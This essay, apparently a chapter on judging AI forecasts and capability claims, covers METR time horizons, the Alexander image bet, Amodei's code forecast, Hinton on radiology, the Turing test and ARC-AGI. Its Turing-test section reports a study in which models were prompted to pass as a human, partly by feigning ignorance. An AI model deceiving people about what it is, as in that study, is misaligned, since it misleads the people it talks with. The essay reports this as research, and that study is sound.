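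The objection about length is partly valid for the largest puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for eight disks and 8,191 for thirteen. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, a complete list for thirteen or more disks would not fit. But the models began to fail at about eight disks, where the list would need only around 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain why they began to fail at that size.

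The objection about impossible puzzles has a similar weakness. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, and that boat can never get six or more pairs across. Failing those impossible puzzles is no evidence about the model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

A third explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake about 73% of the time, 255 moves about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. A graph of its scores would look like a sudden collapse, although nothing about the model changes as the puzzle grows. This would also explain why being told the procedure did not help, since a model that knows the procedure can still make mistakes while following it.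 But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten.

The narrow claim therefore survives, whether or not the failures had a lasting cause. When these models had to write out every move as text, they could not reliably solve fairly small versions of some puzzles. The broader claim that AI in June 2025 couldn't solve a Tower of Hanoi with ten disks is very probably false. A program that solves it is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model that was allowed to write and run code would very probably have succeeded at any size. A fair rerun would have to leave out the impossible crossings, accept a working program as well as a list of moves, and include the best model available that month. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* is right that the results do not establish a fundamental limit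 on reasoning, but it goes too far in suggesting that the question is only whether tests can distinguish "reasoning from typing", because the river crossing with three pairs needs very little typing.

### How long a true claim lasts

A claim that passes all these checks may still be true only for a short time. For some claims, that time can be estimated using the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers first estimate how long a human expert would need for each task in a large collection of mostly software tasks. They then have an AI system try the tasks, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time each task requires. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how long the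 system can work by itself, since AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

Suppose the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A claim that AI cannot do tasks of length *k* × *H* stops being true when 2^(*t*/*d*) equals *k*, and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *d* × log₂ *k*.

A claim that sets a limit at twice today's horizon stays true for one doubling time, and one that sets it at eight times stays true for three. Setting the limit ten times higher keeps the claim true for only about 3.3 more doubling times, whatever the starting point.

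In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models was up to 27 hours. The table shows how many months three claims would last from November 2026. Since the doubling time is uncertain, it also shows results for two other METR estimates, a January 2026 estimate of 89 days (about 2.9 months) and an early 2025 estimate of seven months.

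| "AI cannot do a software task that takes a skilled person ..." | *k* | *d* = 2.9 months | *d* = 3.6 months | *d* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a working week (40 hours) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| a working month (160 hours) | 5.9 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 18 |
| a working year (2,000 hours) | 74 | 18 | 22 | 43 |

With the November figures, a claimed limit of a week's work would stop being true around January 2027, and a limit of a year's work in the autumn of 2028. If six months pass between a test and its publication, as the audit assumed, the horizon roughly triples in the meantime. A paper that correctly reported a limit at twice the horizon at the time of the test would therefore be out of date when it was published.

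These dates are rough. A twofold error in the starting horizon would move the expiry date by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. METR (2026) reported in January that errors of about this size in either direction were normal, and larger for the newest models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The doubling time also depends on which tasks the testers use. When METR (2026) updated its task collection, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. A rough check on the November figure gives a slower rate. The horizon grew from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later, which is 4.75 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that no expiry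 date can be trusted to two decimal places, and perhaps not to one.

A constant doubling time is also an assumption. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) discusses a separate METR report on progress at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Claims would expire sooner than the table shows if progress accelerated further, and could last longer if money or computing power ran short.

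The table covers tasks that AI completes half the time, but people who say that AI "can't do" a job often mean that nobody could rely on it to do the job. A claim about reliability stays true for longer. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon, for example, a claim about 80% reliability would last two more doublings, or about seven months. The judge therefore has to know what success rate the claim was about before giving it an expiry date.

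The formula's largest limitation is the kind of task it covers. METR's trend comes mostly from work that a computer can check, which developers can train models on directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on two tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has measured a doubling time for judgement, so we can't use the formula to estimate how long a claim that AI lacks good judgement about research will stay true. It might last for years or become false with the next release.

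## Deciding whether the predicted event has happened

Once a prediction's deadline has passed, someone has to decide whether the event happened. This decision, called the forecast's resolution, is sometimes easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. The contest organisers had set the problems and the cutoff, so neither side could dispute them. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists this as the only hit among the five forecasts settled by August 2026.

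Most predictions about AI are vaguer than that, and the judge has to supply some of the terms.

### Judge, evidence, date and missing terms

The forecaster should not be the only judge. It is best to have either a judge whom both sides name in advance or several people who rate the result separately. If nobody named a judge, whoever decides can at least publish the rule they used, so that others can apply it and see whether they get the same answer.

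The evidence has to measure the predicted event, but people often use whatever figure is easiest to find. Judging a forecast about how well a system performs requires a test of its performance, not employment statistics.

The judge should assess the prediction against how things stood at the deadline, even if the evidence appears much later. If the forecaster gave a range, the fair deadline is the end of the range. If the event happens after the deadline, the forecast is still wrong, but the judge should report how late the event was, because missing by three months is a much smaller error than missing by thirty years.

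When a prediction leaves out a detail needed to judge it, the judge can list the plausible interpretations, preferably before looking at the results, and work out the verdict under each. Often the verdict is the same under all of them. If it differs, the result is a split verdict. Some predictions are too vague to resolve at all, and then neither the forecaster nor the critics should get credit.

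### Done once, done reliably, in ordinary use, and having an effect

"AI will be able to do this" can refer to at least four outcomes: a system does the task once, a system does it reliably, people use a system for the task in their ordinary work, or that use changes employment, wages or output. One verified example is enough to show that a system has done the task, but showing reliability requires measuring the success rate over many tries. Ordinary use can be checked against records of what people do. Economic effects are the hardest to establish because that requires estimating what would have happened without the AI.

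These outcomes can happen out of order. People use systems that make frequent mistakes if the mistakes are easy to fix, and a reliable system may go unused because of its price or legal restrictions.

Even very good systems can be much worse at doing something reliably than at doing it once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in a family was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, they averaged 85.8%. The least consistent of the 12 models in the paper's chart scored 18.6% on consistency, but at least 98.5% when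 one success was enough.

Part of the gap comes from small errors adding up, as they could in Apple's puzzles. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 54% chance of getting twenty. Someone who sees one impressive answer and someone who needs twenty correct ones can therefore disagree about whether the model "can do" the task.

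The exam probably exaggerates the problem. Its makers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently. The results are good evidence that one success doesn't establish reliability, but a poor estimate of how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

### Scott Alexander's bet on AI pictures

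In June 2022 the best image models could draw most of the things people asked for but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor, who thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete" (about as hard as building human-level AI), bet him $100.

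Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would generate ten images for each of five prompts, using the best image model then available, which Alexander would choose. The fox was one prompt. The others were a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Each prompt also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail for at least three prompts. Gwern Branwen would decide if the bettors disagreed. Because some models refused to draw people, robots could replace the people in the prompts.

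By these terms, a model only has to draw each scene correctly once in ten tries. If each image has a one in ten chance of being right, the model has a 65% chance of passing a given prompt and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five. So a model that got nine out of ten images wrong would probably have won the bet for Alexander.

In September 2022, three months into the bet, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won it with its pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Readers objected that the pictures were not quite right. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its raters to check them. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the best llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. None of them thought any of the robots with a basketball looked like a farmer, and most of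 the balls were orange.

The company also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. None of the guesses for the fox picture mentioned lipstick. This is a useful check because a judge who knows the prompt may see what it describes even if the picture doesn't show it. Alexander also had a stake in the result, and the terms set the test for June 2025 and didn't provide for finishing early. He accepted the raters' verdict of one prompt out of five and agreed to wait.

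Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024. Midjourney failed all five prompts. DALL-E 3 passed two, producing nine good images out of ten for the cat and two out of ten for the farmer. Both passes count equally under the bet's rules, but the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to use the model for work. People betting on prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious with Surge AI's head, Edwin Chen.

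By the end of 2024, the result depended on who was scoring. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, using four images per prompt where the bet allowed ten. Alexander, assessing a claim about Imagen 3 from that December, counted only three, because the fox still had no lipstick and the raven picture was not stained glass. Three would have been enough to win, but he had no independent grader by then and kept the bet open.

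On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, though he made one small allowance by accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Even without that picture, Alexander would have had four correct prompts, and he needed only three.

The bet is therefore settled in Alexander's favor, but its terms were easier to meet than his related predictions. A few months of research had not been enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, also from 2022, he expected a bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 to solve all of these problems within a year or two, but DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts. He was right about the direction of progress but too optimistic about its timing, which the bet's result doesn't show because the deadline allowed three years.

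Vitor's claim was also broader than the bet. When Alexander asked ChatGPT 4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key, it still made mistakes. The five prompts had also been public for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Neither point changes the outcome of the $100 bet, because Vitor accepted the terms. But the result shows only that a model could draw five fairly complicated scenes, which is not enough to conclude that AI had mastered composition in general.

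### When the benchmark changes

Alexander's prompts stayed the same for three years, so the scores from 2022, 2024 and 2025 are roughly comparable, even though different people did the scoring. Benchmarks often change in that time, as their makers remove faulty questions, add harder ones or change how the systems take the test. If a forecast names a score on a benchmark that has a new version by the deadline, a score on the new version may not be enough to judge whether the forecast came true.

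Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined one such change. METR replaced version 1.0 of the task collection behind its time horizons with version 1.1. Costa took the seven systems in his record with results on both and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* × log₂(old horizon)

If *β* were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same amount, so a doubling on the old tasks would also be a doubling on the new ones. Costa estimated *β* at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At 1.206, two systems whose horizons differ by a factor of 2 on the old tasks differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones.

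This adds up over several doublings. If someone had correctly forecast, using version 1.0, that the horizon would grow 16-fold by a certain date, the growth on version 1.1 would be about 28-fold, and the forecast would seem much too cautious. The slope of 1.206 also matches the drop in METR's estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89 when it changed versions, since 109 divided by 1.206 is about 90. This shows that an apparent acceleration can come from a change in the tasks alone, though it doesn't independently confirm the slope, because both figures compare the same two versions.

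Costa calculates that a sample like this, with only seven systems, could reliably detect a difference from a slope of 1 only if it were about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's error bars are wide. Such errors usually make a slope look flatter than it is, so the true distortion could be larger.

Costa is also the only author, and he chose the 62 systems in the audit himself. He says they are not a census. Of the audit's 71 substantive measurements, 52 come from METR. These are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so they can't confirm one another as results from separate laboratories could.

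In another comparison, Costa looked at six systems that took both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On plain percentages the slope was 1.312, so the gaps between systems looked wider on the new test. On a logit scale, which stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.976, so the gaps looked about the same.

A judge can avoid most of this by using the version that was current when the forecaster made the prediction. If nobody has run the latest systems on it, the next best option is to compare the versions using systems with scores on both, preferably many more than seven and spread over the whole range. Otherwise, the judge should mention the change in the verdict and acknowledge that it may have decided the result.

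### Dario Amodei and 90% of code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2025, when he was asked about jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He said programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it.

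The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 for AI writing 90% of code and 10 March 2026 for AI writing nearly all of it. The word "may" makes the second statement too weak to fail outright, and quoting it as a firm forecast changes its meaning. Earlier in the conversation, Amodei had said he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years, but those percentages don't apply to the forecast about code.

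Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The ordinary meaning is code in general, or at least the code that programmers are paid to write, since the question was about employment. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, covers only Anthropic, which it considered a charitable reading. Nothing in the transcript limits the forecast to one company, but he introduced it with "what we are finding", so the narrower reading is worth checking too.

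He also did not say how to measure the share. One could count all the lines that AI produces, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes, or only the lines that developers merge into a shared codebase. Redwood Research estimated from public and private accounts that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines. The share was probably closer to 90% counting every script that was at all useful, but people don't normally include all of those when they talk about the code a programmer has written.

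For code in general, the best-known verdict from around the deadline is weak evidence. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F, with estimates drawn from industry surveys. Mowshowitz gave exactly the same figures in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* and called the forecast definitively false. The figures therefore probably have the same origin, and the two verdicts should count as one piece of evidence.

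Direct measurements exist, but they cover other dates or particular kinds of code. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in public Python code. The paper describes its estimate as current, but Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the result to the end of 2024. That was before Amodei spoke, so the estimate can serve as a starting point for the forecast but can't test it. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted changes to widely used open-source software that were explicitly labelled as involving AI. Many developers add no label, so the true share must be higher, perhaps much higher.

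DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports what developers at more than 400 firms said about their own code. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, warns that the answers probably reflect how much work developers hand to AI more than how many lines of code it writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) gives Anthropic's later figure.

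| Whose code | When | What the figure counts | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code | End of 2024 | Python functions, by automatic detection | 29% | *Who is using AI to code?* |
| All code | Soon after September 2025 | Claude's estimate from surveys | About 40%; 20–25% of code in production | The Information |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Merged lines, by an outside estimate | About 50% | Redwood Research |
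| Over 400 companies | January to March 2026 | Developers' own reports | 27.4% | DX |
| Over 400 companies | April to June 2026 | Developers' own reports | 51.9% | DX |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Code merged into production | Over 80% | The Next Web |
| 5,682 open-source repositories | July 2026 | Changes with an explicit AI label | 5.32% | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |

No single row is strong evidence, but none comes near 90% at the deadline. For code in general, the forecast failed by a wide margin, and the developers' reports suggest it was still far from true in mid-2026. For Anthropic alone, it failed by less. Redwood Research expected the company to take nine to fifteen months to reach 90%. After fourteen months, Anthropic reported more than 80%, which may or may not mean it had reached 90%. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026)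 can easily mislead readers, because it has the higher number in its headline but "more than 80 percent" in its text.

Amodei defended the missed forecast. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company. When the interviewer repeated the claim, he narrowed it to many teams, "not uniformly". Some teams probably had reached 90%. Individual engineers went further. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months. But a few teams and engineers at the company that makes the tool don't represent everyone who writes software.

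Even if AI does write 90% of code, we can infer little about jobs from that, because AI's share can rise without anyone writing less. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI's share is 90%. Anthropic's figures come close to this. Its average engineer now ships about eight times as much code as in 2024, and if Claude writes just over 80% of that, the engineer still writes nearly 1.6 times the whole 2024 amount. Amodei said that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code usually needs just as many engineers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. He also described teams as roughly ten times more productive. But Redwood Research guessed that productivity would less than double at a 90% share, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

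### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

AI Forecast Ledger quotes Hinton as saying in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that it might take ten. The two deadlines were therefore 2021 and late 2026.

The five-year and ten-year figures both belong in the verdict. He forecast five years, which he called obvious, and allowed ten in case he was wrong. Quoting only the five-year figure makes him seem more rigid than he was, but his confidence in that much earlier date is hidden if only the ten-year figure appears.

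AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, using 2021 as the deadline. Like the Boys Who Cried AI archive, it presents a claim about performance but grades that claim by the demand for radiologists and their numbers. Two AI models checked the grade separately and agreed with it. Their agreement is good evidence that the number of radiologists did not fall, but it can't show that this was the right thing to measure.

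If Hinton meant that radiologists would be out of work, he was wrong at both five years and ten. The scorecard cites a rise in the number of US radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, or 17.3%, and a 2025 article that describes a significant shortage. Part of that rise came before Hinton made his prediction in 2016, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in 2026 that the number had grown by about 10% since 2016.

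That still doesn't prove that AI had no effect on their jobs. Without AI, the number might have grown faster, or it might have grown more slowly if AI made readings cheaper and so led doctors to order more scans. To find out, researchers would have to compare hospitals that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. The totals rule out only a collapse large enough to have justified closing the training programmes.

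Performance has to be judged separately, and Hinton's sentence is vague about it because he named no type of scan and no measure of accuracy. He could have meant that one program would beat radiologists at finding one disease, or that AI would do better on most of the scans they read. His advice to stop training radiologists suggests the broader meaning, since the narrower one wouldn't justify it.

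To test the broad reading, researchers would give the same scans to AI systems and practising radiologists, check the answers against confirmed diagnoses, and count both false alarms and missed disease. The scans would have to include rare conditions and poor images in realistic proportions. Hospitals would also need to know how often the system fails badly, which an average score doesn't show.

*Humanity's First Exam* gives some reason for caution about how well AI models read images in general. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. But these results provide little direct evidence about radiology, because the paper tested general models on everyday pictures. A program trained on millions of chest X-rays could read them very well even if it couldn't count the coffee mugs in a photo.

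In 2026, Hinton still thought AI would read nearly all scans, but much later than he had expected. That view is about use, which rules on who may sign a report can delay long after AI is accurate enough. Still, he had good reason to point to superior accuracy if he thought it had arrived on time, and he called the prediction a bad one. On the broad reading, the five-year forecast of better performance should count as a miss. The ten-year version is unproven, and would become a hit only if a comparison of the kind just described showed better performance across many types of scan.

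## Telling a moved standard from a corrected one

When AI passes a test that sceptics expected it to fail, some of them reply that the test never measured the ability in question. Critics call this moving the goalposts, which means changing a standard after the result to avoid admitting that a claim has failed. The sceptics answer that the result showed the test to be a poor measure.

The complaint about moved standards has some merit. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, suggest that as computers came to excel at logic and arithmetic, people may have started to see social intelligence as the human quality that is hardest for machines to imitate. If "real" intelligence always means whatever machines can't do yet, no machine can ever have it, and we learn nothing about machines from the claim that they lack it.

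A test is only evidence of an ability. Whoever chooses it assumes that nothing could pass without the ability, and a machine can prove that assumption wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) recalls people declaring that it was all over for humans. But Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. People who concluded that chess was a poor test of general intelligence had learned something that those who kept the old standard had missed.

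This reply is circular if the only evidence that the system lacks the ability is that it is a machine. Anyone who rejects a test needs separate evidence, such as a system that passes the test but fails a slightly different version. Optimists can also change a standard after the fact, usually by lowering it, as Amodei did when he narrowed his forecast about code to many teams at his own company.

Five questions help to separate a moved standard from a corrected one:

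1. Did anyone state the standard before the result?
2. Would its author have accepted this result at that time?
3. Do people meet the standard when they take the same test?
4. Does the new test measure something that the old one was meant to measure?
5. Does the change also count against the judge's own side?

A correction made after the result can still be right, because some faults only show up once a system exploits them. But it needs better evidence than an objection published years earlier needs.

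### Turing's imitation game

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The machine therefore has to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Turing also expected that by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

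Jones and Bergen ran the three-person version of this game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators had up to five minutes to message a human and an AI system at the same time. Some language models received only basic instructions, and others were also told to play a particular character. The table shows how often interrogators judged the AI system to be the human.

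| System | Students | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1, playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 both beat Turing's 30% in both groups when they played a character. Turing was right about what machines would be able to do, but they did it about 25 years later than he predicted, since no machine was known to have passed this version of the game before. His storage figure was far too low for the models that passed. LLaMA-3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed. He also predicted that people would be able to say that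 machines think without expecting an argument, which hasn't happened yet.

Jones and Bergen set a stricter pass mark than the one in Turing's forecast, and they registered it before running the study. Under their mark, a machine passes only if interrogators do no better than chance. Turing's mark looks too lenient, because ELIZA came within three points of it among the online participants, and with only 73 games that gap could easily be luck.

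Turing argued that if we can't tell a machine from a person in his test, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Critics have objected since at least 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled. Others thought the test was too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person can simply be honest. Brooks was already hoping in 2018 that researchers and the press would outgrow the test. A critic who repeats those old objections now is not moving the standard. Someone who cited machines' failures at the test as proof that they couldn't think, and found flaws in it only after GPT-4.5 passed, has moved it.

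The conversations support the critics. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged someone to be human for not knowing something, they were usually right. The successful prompt had the model play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and did not know much about the world. A machine can therefore improve its score by appearing to know less, which is odd for a test of intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the game directly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

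They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because to win a game the machine has to seem more human than a real person. This is not very convincing, because if interrogators judge by typing style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who writes differently. When GPT-4.5 played in character, interrogators picked the real person as the human only 27% of the time, so they must often have been matching both players to a stereotype. This also means losing the game can't show a lack of intelligence.

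Rejecting the game as a measure of intelligence is therefore a long-standing correction. But the critics still have to accept that the study showed a machine can hold a five-minute conversation that most people can't tell from a human one. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for guessing correctly. These changes would be fair if researchers settled on them before the next result and kept a real person in every game.

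### Chollet's ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how good it is at any one task. He made every puzzle different so that memorised answers would not help.

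The foundation released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same kind, in March 2025. A year later it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the early official scores on these games. The latest results are in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

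| Version | Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | About 20% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | ARC Prize Foundation |
| 2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% | Faisal |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
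| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Zeng and colleagues |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning kept between moves | ARC Prize |

A critic could easily find this suspicious. The second version came out three months after o3's success on the first, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". AI will always score low at first on tests built to that aim, so a low score at launch is weak evidence about AI in general.

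Still, the case for a correction is fairly strong. Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019, and playing an unfamiliar game fits it at least as well as solving a grid puzzle does. The third version also wasn't a response to defeat on the second. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates the third version's preview to July 2025, and the winner of that year's competition scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

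The foundation also found a specific fault in the older puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so it had very probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. This is separate evidence that a system could do well without adapting to anything very new, though it doesn't prove that the model had memorised any hidden answers or show how much of its score came from practice.

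The comparison with people is weaker. At launch the foundation said that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%, but these figures measure different things. A game counted as solvable if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. The AI score depends on efficiency. For each completed level, it is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

up to a cap, where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is roughly the median number taken by the people who finished the level. Someone who needs twice as many actions as *h* scores 25%, and someone who gives up scores zero. Because *h* leaves out everyone who gave up, an ordinary person would probably score below 100%.

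The later change in testing conditions favoured AI. At launch the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no extra software. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test left out two settings, one that keeps a model's reasoning from move to move and one that condenses long histories. By September the foundation was publishing scores with and without such settings.

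This looks like a real correction, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move and the settings are useful for many other tasks. The settings differ from the custom programs that the foundation had good reason to exclude. One of those programs raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

*ARC-AGI-3* said that a system would beat the test by matching human efficiency on private games it had never seen. GPT-6 Astra has essentially done so on the set the foundation uses for commercial models, taking fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Anyone who cited the launch scores to show that AI can't explore an unfamiliar environment had to drop that claim within six months. The foundation can consistently deny that this result amounts to human-level AI, because it did not define passing that way. But it presented the scores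 as a sign of how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, so it should now say that AI is a good deal closer.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and founder of several robot companies, published *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018 (Brooks, 2018). He gave most of the predictions an earliest year, a latest year or both, and promised to score them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he says he has never changed the original text or dates, only the comments beside them (Brooks, 2026).

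The 2018 post gives 2022 as the earliest year for a first, limited driverless taxi service, but the recent scorecards give 2021. This may be a slip, and it doesn't affect his verdict, since he denies that any such service has been truly driverless, but the discrepancy is a good reason for readers to keep their own copy of the original prediction.

A standard can move even when its wording stays the same, if the meaning of the words was never clear. In 2018 Brooks wrote that a flying car must be able to drive anywhere an ordinary car can. Companies now call electric aircraft that can't drive "flying cars", and he is right not to count them, because he set the driving requirement in advance.

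Brooks was less careful with "driverless". He forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early. But Waymo's remote staff sometimes step in, for example by telling a car to go around a parked truck. Brooks therefore added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened early but aren't what people had been promised.

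His defence is that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving car" to mean one that needed no human help once it knew where to go. That is plausible, and on this view the companies lowered the standard by keeping the old name for a lesser product. But the 2018 post doesn't mention remote operators, and a condition that makes the judge's own forecast correct needs more support than his memory of what everyone meant.

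The post gives Brooks a better defense, because he wrote there that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" whose owners were making money. He now puts Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million, but that figure doesn't show whether Waymo makes a profit. A fair verdict would be that his forecast missed by about eight years on what passengers would be able to do, but remains open on when there would be a profitable business, which is what he said he meant.

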